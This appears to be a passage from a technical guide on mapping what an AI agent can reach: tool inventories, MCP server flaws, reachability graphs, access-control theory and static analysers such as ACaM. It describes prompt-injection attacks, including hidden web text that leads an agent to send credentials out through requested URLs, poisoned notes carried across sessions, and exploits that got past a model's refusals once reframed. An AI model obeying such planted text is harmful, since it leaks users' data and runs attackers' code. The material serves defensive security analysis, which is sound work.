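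When listing the people an agent can reach, the analyst has to watch how they work. A written procedure may require someone to review every reply, but the reviewer's screen might show the text of a link without its destination. The list should also include people with no official role in reviewing the output, such as an engineer who pastes the agent's suggested commands into a terminal.

tianpan.co's *The Pre-Launch Blast Radius Inventory* (2026), a practitioner's checklist, suggests some further columns. One is where the record of each action is kept and for how long, which an investigator will need after an incident. Another is the worst result of combining a tool with any other tool on the list. The checklist's author thinks that most teams leave that column out.

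### How often descriptions differ from the code

Reading every tool's code is slow, but relying on the descriptions instead is risky because some don't match the code. Santra and colleagues cite a mismatch rate of 10% to 13%, though the two ends of that range come from separate studies that counted different things.

The 10% comes from *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to compare the descriptions of tools with their code. The study collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, but 2,170 of the tools had no description to compare. Among the other 17,030 tools, 1,907 had a description that did not match the code, which is 9.93% of all the tools or 11.2% of those with a description. At least one tool was mismatched on 35% of the servers.

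The researchers also checked 400 of the results by hand. Eight of the 200 flagged tools had no mismatch, and five of the 200 passed tools did have one. Applying both error rates to the whole collection would raise the share of mismatches to about 13% of the tools with descriptions, because the program passed far more tools than it flagged. However, the correction for missed mismatches is based on only five cases.

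In 35.4% of the mismatches, the description included something the code didn't do, which may waste the agent's time but gives it no extra access. Another 24.8%, or about 2.8% of all tools with descriptions, were undeclared side effects, such as changing the permissions on a folder or sending the user's search terms to an outside server. The remaining mismatches include vague descriptions and undeclared functions, such as a search of "local files" that also searches cloud storage. On these figures, roughly 3% to 7% of descriptions leave out something that an inventory should contain.

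The 13% comes from Li and colleagues, who compared the code of 10,240 servers with each project's README and similar files and found that 1,393 of the servers matched less than 80%. A README that leaves out a function isn't necessarily deceptive, and the tool's own description may still include it. But some of the omissions are serious. The documentation of `longport-mcp`, which connects agents to a trading service, omits the functions that submit and cancel orders. `zerops-mcp` is supposed to be read-only, but its code can change users' information.

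Many mismatches probably come from carelessness, such as when a developer updates the code but not the description. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions containing hidden instructions to the model and found none, although his scanner would have missed disguised ones. An undeclared side effect extends the agent's reach whether or not anyone intended it. An analyst who can't read all the code should start with the tools that hold credentials or can contact the network.

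### Servers that more than one person uses

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. An agent that can contact any web address can therefore use more than 3,000 of these servers without a credential, so a list of its credentials understates what it can reach.

Most of the open servers the researchers sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. But one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

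All 119 OAuth servers that the researchers tested had at least one flaw, and many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. The 119 were not a random sample of the 2,428 OAuth servers. The researchers could test only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and strict company access controls kept them out of 316 of those, so the best-protected servers are probably missing from the result.

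Authentication may also fail to separate one legitimate user from another. Suppose a salesperson connects their mailbox to an MCP server that the support agent also uses. The server stores the authorisation so that the salesperson doesn't have to log in again. If the server doesn't check who is calling, the support agent can read the salesperson's mail. This requires no stolen password, and the mail service can't distinguish the two callers.

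Huang and colleagues call this caller identity confusion. They analysed 6,137 servers and ran some of the tools when the code alone was inconclusive. Of these servers, 2,846 (46.4%) either lacked authorisation or stored it and reused it for later calls. The weakness was common even among popular projects.

That percentage doesn't show how many servers an outsider could exploit. A server that runs on one person's computer and accepts requests only from the program that started it has only one caller, so it can't mistake one caller for another. For a shared server, the inventory should include every account that anyone has connected to it, unless the code checks each caller's identity. The analyst should also note that other callers may be able to use the support agent's authorisation.

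### When to make a new list

An agent's tools can change without anyone at the company doing anything. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that when a client program connects to an MCP server, it requests the server's current list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's input. The server may return a different list the next day.

The public MCP registry, where developers publish their servers, is of limited help because it doesn't record tool definitions. Kraishan compared the information it does record across the published versions of 8,900 servers. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The network address moved to a different host in 4.2% of cases, and the protocol doesn't notify clients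 that have already installed the server. Kraishan says most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change. He followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, while 3.3% changed their description. The studies are compatible because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and looked at their whole history. Even at Bharti's rate, a company that uses ten servers picked at random would have about a 72% chance of at least one entry changing in a month.

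Pinning a tool to a fixed software version is a sensible precaution, but the tool's behaviour can still change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers hadn't changed. A different response doesn't prove that a tool can reach anything new, and this kind of test would miss a tool that started copying data to a stranger while its responses stayed the same.

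Servers also disappear. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared within three days. If an agent keeps sending requests to an abandoned address and someone else registers the name, that person will receive them.

Changes inside the company are slower. A team gives the agent a permission for a new task, and nobody removes it when the task ends. *Blast Radius Containment*, a practitioner's guide, calls this "authorization creep" and recommends periodic reviews. Replacing the model doesn't require a new list.

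The analyst should redo part of the list when certain things change. Several of the checks for these changes use a hash, a short code that is computed from a file or text and changes when the contents do.

| Change | What to list again | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A server adds, removes or rewrites a tool | The tool, its arguments and its code | Compare a hash of the server's tool list at each connection |
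| A server moves to another host | The destination and any credentials it receives | Block the new host until someone approves it |
| Someone updates or reinstalls a tool's software | Its code, files and network destinations | Compare hashes of the packages and repeat saved test requests |
| A token gains a scope or an account joins a group | Everything that the credential now opens | Set an alert on the identity system's log |
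| Someone connects an account to a shared server | That account and its data | Ask the server's operator to report new connections |
| Another agent or job starts using the agent's memory | The memory and whatever the newcomer can reach | Check the storage system's access log |
| A reviewer gets new duties or a different screen | What the reviewer can see and do | Ask the team's manager to report it |
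| A fixed period passes | The whole list | Put a date in the calendar |

A full review catches changes that would be missed by rechecking only the servers that have changed most often. In Bharti's test on registry descriptions, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and about 10% once he counted new arrivals. Only 5% of servers had changed their description before, so past changes could not be used to predict which of the others would change. He recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes and reviewing the full catalogue at regular intervals.

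## Drawing the graph and finding the paths

An inventory of what the support agent can reach lists the case database, the notes file and the nightly job as separate entries. A reachability graph connects these entries so that the analyst or a short program can find paths, such as the one that takes customer data through the notes file and the nightly job to the partner company.

### Nodes, links and paths

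The graph has a node for each data store, program, service and person in the inventory. A link runs from one node to another wherever data or control can pass in that direction. For data, the link follows the way the data moves, regardless of who asked for it. When the agent requests a case from the database, for example, the link runs from the database to the model. Fetching a web page creates two links, because the request carries an address out and the response brings a page back.

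| From | To | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| web | model | The text of any page the agent fetches |
| model | web | The address of each request, which the model writes |
| customer | cases | The messages that customers send |
| cases | model | The text of any of the 40,000 cases |
| model | notes | Whatever the agent appends |
| notes | sync job | The whole file, every night |
| sync job | partner | A copy of the file |
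| model | outbox | Draft replies |
| outbox | approver | Draft replies |
| approver | customer | The replies that the approver lets through |

The graph is a pair G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links, each an ordered pair (u, v). A path from u to v is a sequence of nodes that begins at u, ends at v and follows a link at every step. The transitive closure of the graph is the set of pairs (u, v) for which a path from u to v exists. The support agent's graph has nine nodes, which make 72 ordered pairs of different nodes. Links join 10 of those pairs directly, and the transitive closure contains 51.

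Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds everything that is reachable from a chosen node:

1. Mark the starting node and put it in a queue.
2. Take the node at the front of the queue and follow each link that leaves it.
3. If a link leads to an unmarked node, mark that node, record where the link came from, and add the node to the back of the queue.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

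The marked nodes are the reachable ones, and the analyst can use the records to trace a path back to the start. Each node enters the queue at most once and the search follows each link at most once, so the number of steps is proportional to |V| + |E|, the number of nodes plus the number of links. Running the search from every node produces the whole closure in a number of steps proportional to |V| × (|V| + |E|). For a company with 10,000 nodes and 100,000 links, one search takes about 110,000 steps and the closure about 1.1 billion, which an ordinary computer can finish in far less time than it takes to compile the inventory.

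A search starting from the support agent's cases first reaches the model, then the web, notes and outbox, then the sync job and approver, and finally the partner and customer.

The search records only one shortest path to each node, so a second route to the same node would not appear. Listing every path is impractical in a large graph because the number of paths can grow exponentially. After deciding how to block one path, an analyst should therefore delete the blocked link and search again.

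### Why the model connects every input to every output

An engineer can often split a conventional program into smaller nodes. If the code extracts a single exchange rate from a web page and discards the rest, the engineer can show that nothing else on the page affects the output. A language model can't be split this way, because its input is all "glued together" into one sequence of tokens, as Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The graph therefore has to connect every link into the model to every link out of it.

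This assumption accounts for most of the support agent's closure. Among the eight nodes other than the model, 38 ordered pairs have a path between them, but only nine would if the model were removed.

The assumption also overstates the risk. A path through the model shows that an instruction on a web page could cause the agent to disclose a case, but not how often the model would follow it. Some paths in the closure are far-fetched. For example, data would flow from the approver to the partner only if an approved reply influenced what a customer wrote back and the agent then copied that into the notes.

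Timing can rule out other paths. If the harness clears the model's input between tasks, a case that the agent read on Monday can't appear in a web request on Tuesday unless the agent saved it somewhere. An analyst can represent this by drawing a separate model node for each session and connecting these nodes only through the storage the sessions share.

A path therefore means that the agent may be able to reach the target, a "maybe" in Miller and Shapiro's sense. If there is no path, the agent cannot reach the target, provided the graph includes every link. But a skilled agent may create links that did not exist when the analyst drew the graph.

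### Leak paths and injection paths

The analyst narrows the 51 pairs to the ones that matter by marking which nodes hold secrets, which contain text that strangers can write, and which are outside the company. A leak path runs from a source that holds secrets to a sink outside the company, and an injection path runs from an untrusted source to the model.

An outsider who wants to steal data through the agent usually needs both a path for giving the agent instructions and a leak path for getting the data out. Either path can cause harm on its own. An agent can disclose a customer's details along a leak path by mistake, and a stranger who can reach the model can have it write false notes even if nothing secret leaves the company.

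The support agent has two injection paths, web → model and customer → cases → model. The second is easier to overlook because the case database belongs to the company and requires a credential. Willison makes the same point about email, where anyone who knows the address can send instructions to an assistant that reads the inbox. The case database is both a source of secrets and an untrusted source, and customers could still plant instructions if the agent lost its web access.

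Attackers have begun to plant malicious instructions on public pages. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide for security teams from the security company Sophos, McKerchar cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. He adds that the best-known attacks are still researchers' demonstrations.

From the cases, three leak paths lead out of the company:

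| Outside sink | Path | Does a person decide before the data leaves? |
|---|---|---|
| Any website | cases → model → web | No |
| The partner company | cases → model → notes → sync job → partner | No |
| A customer | cases → model → outbox → approver → customer | Yes |

On the path to the web, the agent puts text from a case into the address of a page on the attacker's site and requests that page. The attacker's server records the address, so the attacker gets the text even if the page doesn't exist. Each address can hold only so much text, but the agent can make many requests. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes a similar attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity, a programming tool. Hidden text in a web page disguised as a guide for programmers led the model to collect credentials and code, then send them out by browsing to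 a malicious site.

The path to the partner is slower and needs no unusual action by anyone. The agent copies details from a case into the notes, perhaps because they seem useful, and the job delivers them that night. An attacker would benefit only if they had access to the partner's copy, but disclosing the details may breach the customers' privacy no matter who reads them.

Bishop and Snyder analysed this kind of indirect transfer in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). Their example resembles Miller and Shapiro's Alice and Bob, except that Charlie passes a copy of his file to Baker through a shared mailbox. If a third user, Abel, can obtain the right to read the mailbox, he can read the copy too, though Charlie may have meant it only for Baker.

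They proved that information can flow in this way exactly when a chain of reads and writes connects the file to the recipient and an active party performs each read and write. The path to the partner meets this condition because the model reads the cases and writes to the notes, and the job reads the notes and writes to the partner.

The main danger on the path to the customer is that a reply to one person includes details from someone else's case. The approver can catch this, but McKerchar warns that people who receive too many requests approve them without reading them.

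The approval has no effect on the other two paths. To confirm this, the analyst deletes the approver from the graph and searches again from the cases. The customer is no longer reachable, but the web and the partner still are. The search now reaches only what the agent can bring about before a person makes a decision, so this step also helps to find the maximum completed effect.

### Two short rules, tested on the support agent

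Drawing a graph takes time, and many developers use a short rule instead. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three properties of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data. In that agent's graph, a secret source and an untrusted source both have paths to the model, and the model has a path to an outside sink. The support agent has all three properties, so the rule correctly classifies it as dangerous.

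Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the rule covers only theft. An attacker who had the agent fill the notes with false information would harm the partner without stealing anything.

People can also misapply the rule if they check only the list of tools. Suppose the company removed the agent's web access and its outbox. The remaining tools would read cases and append to an internal file, and neither looks like external communication. The path to the partner would still be open, and customers could still plant instructions in their messages. Willison's wording covers this case, because the notes can carry stolen data out, but only someone who knew about the nightly job would realise that.

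Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Because [C] includes changing state, the rule covers false notes as well as theft. It would also flag the version of the support agent without web access or an outbox, since appending to a file changes state.

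The full support agent has all three properties, and the company's existing approver isn't enough to satisfy the rule because the agent can send information through the web and the notes as well as by email. In one of Meta's examples, an email assistant satisfies the rule if a person checks each draft before it goes out, because that assistant can only send information by email. Meta's travel assistant is more like the support agent, and its safeguards are broader. It needs confirmation for every action and can't visit web addresses it has composed itself. Applying the rule correctly therefore requires finding every route out of the model, which is most of the work of drawing the graph.

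Willison objected to an early version of Meta's diagram, which labelled every combination of two properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more accurate but harder to apply, because the notes file may look unimportant until someone discovers that a partner relies on it.

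The rule can also miss attacks that span sessions, because it applies to one session at a time. Suppose the harness also loaded the notes at the start of every session, which would add a link from notes to model. On Monday, an agent without access to the cases reads a malicious page and copies a hidden instruction into the notes. On Tuesday, a session with access to the cases loads those notes. If the company trusts its own notes, Monday's session has only [A] and [C] and Tuesday's has only [B] and [C], so both satisfy the rule. A graph with a node for each session would show a path from the web through the notes to Tuesday's model. McKerchar compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that loads in every session, and recommends logging each write to memory as a security event.

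Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and lists agents' own mistakes among the things it does not address. Both rules help identify dangerous designs quickly. But McKerchar points out that the agents people most want tend to have all three properties, so the rules will flag many agents that a company intends to keep. The company then has to decide which links to restrict, which requires knowing the paths.

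### When the agent can change who has access

The support agent's links stay fixed while it works. Other agents can change the graph by sharing a folder, adding an account to a group or giving a helper agent a token. For those agents, the analyst has to consider every graph that such changes could produce, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever access file X.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no single method can answer this question for every system. They took an access matrix like Lampson's and added a fixed set of commands that can change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a list of simple operations, such as adding or removing a right in a cell, or creating a row or column. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it.

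A matrix is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that lacked it. Almost any useful system is unsafe in this sense, because owners share their files. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend deleting trusted users from the matrix before running the test, much as the analyst deletes the approver from the support agent's graph.

Their proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape as a user who owns the next user in line. The symbol in the cell is a right that the user holds over itself. The user at the machine's current position also holds a right over itself that stands for the machine's state. Each move of the machine becomes a command. The right that stands for the final state appears in the matrix only if the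 machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide whether any given matrix is safe could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

According to Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question is undecidable even in systems that never remove rights or anything else. It becomes decidable if the commands can't create new users or objects, but answering it may take impractically long in the worst case.

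Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm that solves the problem for systems in which every command performs a single operation. Few real systems are that simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in a proof of how hard the problem is for single-operation systems, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

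The result applies to arbitrary sets of commands, and an analyst can still prove that a particular deployment is safe. One way to make the question tractable is to fix the commands in advance. The take-grant model does this, and in 1977 Lipton and Snyder published an algorithm for it whose running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph. Besides ordinary rights such as reading and writing, the model has two special ones:

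- *Take*: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- *Grant*: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.

Active parties can also create new nodes and give up rights.

Rights can move in directions that these rules don't obviously allow. Suppose a coordinating agent can grant rights to a worker but can't take any from it, and the worker can read the payroll. The coordinator can still get the right to read the payroll through a sequence that Bishop and Snyder describe. It creates a new object over which it has both the take and grant rights, then gives the worker the grant right over that object. The worker grants the object its right to read the payroll, and the coordinator takes that right from the object. The worker has to cooperate, but an attacker might get it to do so by planting an instruction.

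When every node is an active party, the direction of the take and grant links doesn't matter. A party can acquire a right exactly when a chain of these links connects it to someone who already holds that right. Passive objects, such as files, add some conditions about direction, but the analyst can still run the test on the original graph without simulating the new nodes that parties might create, so the time required is again proportional to |V| + |E|.

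Like other worst-case analyses, this one assumes everyone cooperates. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, showed how to calculate the smallest number of parties that must act for a right to move. He also allowed for an owner who is deceived into taking part in a theft. For agents, it makes sense to count only the parties an attacker would have to win over. The nightly job runs every night regardless, so the path to the partner requires an attacker to influence only the model. The path to the customer also requires a careless approver.

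If a company's sharing rules don't fit the take-grant model, an analyst can still get a cautious answer by adding every right that any permitted change could add, treating all new objects of the same kind as one node, and repeating until there are no more rights to add. This process always ends. It may report paths that could never arise in practice, but when it finds no path, that result is reliable as long as none of the rules depends on someone lacking a right.

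### Permissions that several agents hold between them

Agents can combine their permissions even when none of them grants its rights to another. Suppose a billing agent reads the shared notes and can issue refunds. The support agent has no permission to issue refunds and cannot send the billing agent requests. But if it writes in the notes that a customer is owed money, the billing agent may issue the refund. A web page that hijacks the support agent could therefore cause a refund through both models.

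Network engineers faced a similar problem with computers that each had security approval for certain kinds of data. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm that checks whether connections between approved computers let an attacker pass data improperly without defeating any computer rated as safe for that flow.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, applies a search of this kind to a company's agents. Each node in his "influence graph" is an agent, and agent U may influence agent V if U can write to something V can read. If two agents can exchange messages, he assumes influence runs both ways, because the answer to a request may contain a planted instruction. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach in this graph. The support agent's effective autonomy would therefore include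 refunds.

The graph leaves out influence that seems too minor to matter. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top and individual files or queues at the bottom, and defines the distance between two actions as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. The distance is F/2 if the smallest shared unit is the whole company (D = 0) and F/8 if it is a top-level division (D = 1). For two agents U and V that share a resource, Parisel takes the largest distance between anything U can write and anything V can read, and draws the link only if that distance is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

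He then looks for three kinds of dangerous combination:

- an agent that can approve access for another agent can also influence that agent;
- an agent can influence whoever approves its own access;
- one agent can influence another, and between them they can reach parts of the company that should stay separate.

One of Parisel's invented examples shows why reviewing each agent separately isn't enough. A requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue. A deciding agent reads the evidence and writes its decision to another queue, which can release a protected file to the requesting agent. The requesting agent's permissions span a distance of only 0.055. Including the deciding agent's actions raises the distance to 0.219, still well within the limit of 0.5 that Parisel sets for a single agent. But the pair fails the test because the requesting agent supplies the evidence for a decision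 about its own access.

Building and searching the graph takes modest computation. Comparing the actions of n agents with up to m actions each takes at most n(n − 1)m² steps, or about 25 million for 100 agents with 50 actions each. The search then takes time proportional to n(n + |E|).

Because of the threshold, the graph cannot reliably show that no path exists. In the same example, the deciding agent can influence the requesting agent through the decision queue, but the distance is only 0.014, so the graph omits the link. This is harmless there because the link in the other direction already exposes the problem. In another company, the omitted link might be the only connection between a web page and a payment. Links across small distances can also be dangerous, since two agents in the same department can do serious damage together, and the distance between a harmless read and a destructive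 deletion of the same file is zero. Setting θ to zero keeps every link but leaves more combinations to review.

Parisel presents his results as configurations that deserve review, not as proof that an attack would work. His model ignores the order of events and assumes that an agent can use every permission held by the agents it influences. He has not measured how many of the combinations it flags would be dangerous in a real company.

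## Deriving the graph from source code

An analyst who draws the reachability graph by hand can miss links, such as a value that one tool writes to memory and another reads. Many of these links are visible in the agent's source code, so a program can find them. But most existing programs that do this assume that the code determines what runs next, when in an agent the model often determines it.

### Why conventional analysers lose the path

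Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. One common form, taint analysis, marks data from a chosen source, such as a password file, and follows it through every assignment and function call to check whether it reaches a chosen sink, such as a network request. The analysis can follow a value from one function to another because a line of code passes it.

An agent's source code often has no line connecting two of its tools, because the model chooses which tools to call during each run. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AgentFlow* that an analyser can't predict a single sequence of calls from the code, so it has to allow for every sequence the code permits.

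Analysers also lose track of data when it passes through the model. The widely used CodeQL and Semgrep lose every such flow because they never treat a model's reply as tainted, according to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). An engineer can tell an analyser to assume that whatever enters the model also comes out. Santra and colleagues tried this with Pysa, Meta's analyser for Python, on 14 agents in which they had planted leaks. Pysa's average score for reconstructing the leaks fell from 0.342 to 0.225 out of 1. The assumption helped considerably on one agent, but it made Pysa lose three leaks that it had otherwise traced almost completely. In those three, a tool sent the secret out without involving the model.

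*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) found a similar weakness with a different test. The researchers' analyser, written for agents, found 40 of 42 known flaws, while Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, another conventional analyser, found 11. Ten of the flaws were in MCP configuration files, which neither conventional tool interprets. The researchers both wrote the analyser and chose the flaws, so the margin may overstate its advantage. The analyser follows data only within single functions, so it can't trace a leak from one tool to another.

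### How ACaM builds its graph

ACaM, a program by Santra and colleagues, combines static analysis with a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 by default) and labels code "unknown" when it can't interpret it. The researchers illustrate it with a news tool and a preferences tool that share a dictionary called `STATE`. `get_news` fetches headlines with an access token and also saves the token in `STATE`. `sync_prefs` sends all of `STATE`, including the token, to a preferences server.

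ACaM divides the code into components: the loop that runs the agent, the tools, and the helper functions they use. It adds a node for the model, which has no source code. It then looks for channels through which data enters or leaves a component, such as files, environment variables, network requests and shared memory. Fixed rules match the common channels, and the model reviews the results and adds rules for unfamiliar libraries. If the model invents a channel, the rule for it matches nothing in the code. The example has four channels: the two network requests, `STATE`, and the environment variable that holds the token.

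Each channel starts with one of three labels: public, internal or secret. The rules label the token secret because of its variable's name, and `STATE` internal by default. They label the network requests public, which here means that an outsider may control the data. The model also proposes labels, and ACaM keeps the higher of the two, so the model can raise a label but not lower it.

Static analysis then follows the data on two tracks. The leak track follows secrets towards the outside, and the injection track follows untrusted text towards the model, its memory or shared storage. A single scale from public to secret would not be enough. If a tool combined a password with text from a stranger, ACaM would give the result the higher label, secret, and lose the information that some of the text came from a stranger. In the example, the token goes on the leak track and the news service's response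 on the injection track.

ACaM examines the components that write to a channel before those that read from it. Here, it first finds that `get_news` puts the token in `STATE`, so it raises the label on `STATE` to secret. This order lets it identify `sync_prefs` as a tool that reads a secret.

For every component, ACaM then answers 19 standard questions, such as whether the component reads secrets, may leak them or runs generated code. The model can propose further questions for a particular agent. Static analysis determines most answers, and the model can't change those. Other answers depend on what the code is for. A check on `user.role` and a check on `user.lang` have the same structure, but only the first controls privileges. The model judges such cases one component at a time, and it can make an answer conditional on what another component does.

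ACaM checks these conditions against the answers it already has, and repeats the check until a round changes nothing. Once an answer becomes yes or no, it never changes, so the process must end. ACaM then marks any condition still open as "unknown".

| Question | After the model's judgments | After the repeated checks |
|---|---|---|
| Does `get_news` read a secret? | Yes | Yes |
| Does `get_news` leak a secret itself? | No, because the news service needs the token | No |
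| Does `sync_prefs` read a secret? | Only if `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | Yes |
| Does `sync_prefs` leak a secret? | Only if `get_news` writes one to `STATE` | Yes |
| Does `get_news` pass on a secret that then leaks? | Only if `sync_prefs` leaks one | Yes |

The last stage searches the graph for paths without using a model. ACaM has nine families of patterns, each specifying where a path starts, where it ends and what properties the components along it must have. In the example, the pattern for leaked secrets matches the path from the token through `get_news`, `STATE` and `sync_prefs` to the preferences server.

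Santra and colleagues say that the model can never override a fact that static analysis has established. This holds for the labels and the settled answers, but the model's instructions for reviewing channels let it reject a candidate as a false alarm. If it wrongly rejected `STATE`, the graph would have no link between the two tools, and no later stage would restore it.

### Tests with known answers

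To measure accuracy, the researchers worked out the correct answers to the 19 standard questions by hand for 24 agents. Ten were real agents from GitHub, and the other 14 were versions of those ten with planted leaks. ACaM scored 98.3% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers and weights rare answers as heavily as common ones. Models that read the code without static analysis scored 81.4%, even though the researchers counted only the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

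ACaM still scored 93.4% with its model switched off. About 85% of the improvement from adding the model comes from three of the 24 agents, two of which are versions of the same program. Static analysis alone did nearly as well for most of the others.

The second test used the 14 agents with planted leaks. For each leak, ACaM had to identify seven facts, including the secret, the function that read it, the sequence of functions it passed through and the point where it left. ACaM averaged 0.980, with half marks for partly correct facts. The best model-only baseline, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.903, and the best conventional analyser, Pysa, averaged 0.342. The models were good at naming the secret and the exit point, but 40% of the time they failed to give the full sequence of functions, which an engineer needs to decide where to block the leak. ACaM failed to give it 7% of the time.

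The researchers modelled the leaks on publicly disclosed attacks, but they knew how ACaM works when they planted them. ACaM may do less well on leaks that developers create by accident.

### Paths in unmodified agents

Santra and colleagues then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents from GitHub, with an average of about six tools. ACaM found 123 paths rated critical, of which 107 could let an attacker run code and 16 exposed credentials. The researchers checked all 123 by hand and confirmed that each exists in the code.

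Nobody checked most of the other results that way. ACaM reported about 1,800 less severe paths, 1,692 of them for indirect prompt injection, and these counts depend on a verifier model. The verifier is also Sonnet 4.6, and it sees ACaM's evidence along with the source code. It accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium-severity ones. Either nearly all the candidates were real or the verifier tends to accept ACaM's findings even when they are wrong, and the rates don't show which. The accuracy scores on the 24 annotated agents do not have this problem, because people supplied the correct answers.

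Wang and colleagues' program, AgentFlow, looks for ways a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool, and it reported such risks in 238 of 5,399 agent programs. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real, but AgentFlow treated the tool at the end of it as more dangerous than it was. For example, some tools could read a database but not change it. The researchers also found nine missed risks among 100 agents that AgentFlow had not flagged. AgentFlow and ACaM look for different things, so the 73% doesn't apply to ACaM's 1,800 paths, but it is a reason to have people check them.

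Ten working exploits against nine of the agents are the strongest evidence that some of ACaM's paths matter. The researchers ran them on their own computers with synthetic data. Six ran an attacker's code. In one of these, a poisoned search result led the agent to run code in an unsandboxed Python interpreter. Another exploit retrieved other customers' records in two of four attempts.

All ten exploits worked on agents running Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with little safety training, and nine worked on the first attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5, which has had much more safety training, blocked the blunt versions, but all ten succeeded once the researchers framed the prompts more subtly. They did not test the larger Claude models, which might resist more of the exploits.

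For at least two of the exploits, the choice of model makes no difference. The agent loads a tampered file when it starts, and the file runs code before the model has made any decision. An attacker would need to be able to write files on the same machine. A company can fix flaws like these by changing the code, whichever model it uses. The prompt-injection paths are harder to remove, because many agents have to read text from strangers to do their work.

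### Where the source code runs out

ACaM reads only Python, and it can't read code that runs on someone else's server. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent with a remote email tool, whose code contains the tool's name, the server's address and a setting that requires approval, but nothing about what the server does with a message. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 21,097 MCP servers, of which 17,919 were open source, so the code for about 15% was unavailable for analysis. Even when a hosted server's code is published, it may differ from what the operator runs.

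Some of ACaM's errors come from two deliberate choices, which can produce paths that would never occur in practice. Once untrusted text or a secret has reached the model, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient, as an analyst does when drawing the graph by hand. It also keeps the data's label unchanged when the code cleans the data, because whether the cleaning is good enough depends on where the data goes next.

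Other errors are more dangerous because they can make ACaM miss leaks. If a program puts together a file name while it runs, ACaM can't tell which file it will open, so it labels the contents internal by default. Labelling them all secret would catch more leaks but would swamp the results with false alarms. ACaM also skips components that write to one another in a circle, though none of the 43 agents had this structure. The absence of a path in ACaM's graph is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be in a graph that includes every link.

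On the support agent, ACaM should find that the agent can write case details to the notes. If the nightly job's code is in a different repository, ACaM would not find the copy that goes to the partner company. The agent's code also might not show whether the agent's database credential can open one case or all 40,000. The analyst still needs the inventory for both.

### Analysing a smaller part of the agent

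Other programs examine a smaller part of the agent at a time. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, uses AgentSecGraph to analyse individual sensitive operations. Xu and colleagues study individual model calls with a method called PRISM. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, check individual MCP servers with mcp-sec-audit.

| Program | What it can find | What it can miss |
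|---|---|---|
| ACaM | Leaks and injections that pass through several tools | Remote code, and the rights attached to a credential |
| AgentSecGraph | Where an operation's input comes from, and any checks on it | Chains that run through several tools |
| PRISM | Whether an input affected a model's reply | The effect of inputs that nobody tried |
| mcp-sec-audit | Commands, file access and network use by one server | Chains across servers, and behaviour that the test inputs don't trigger |

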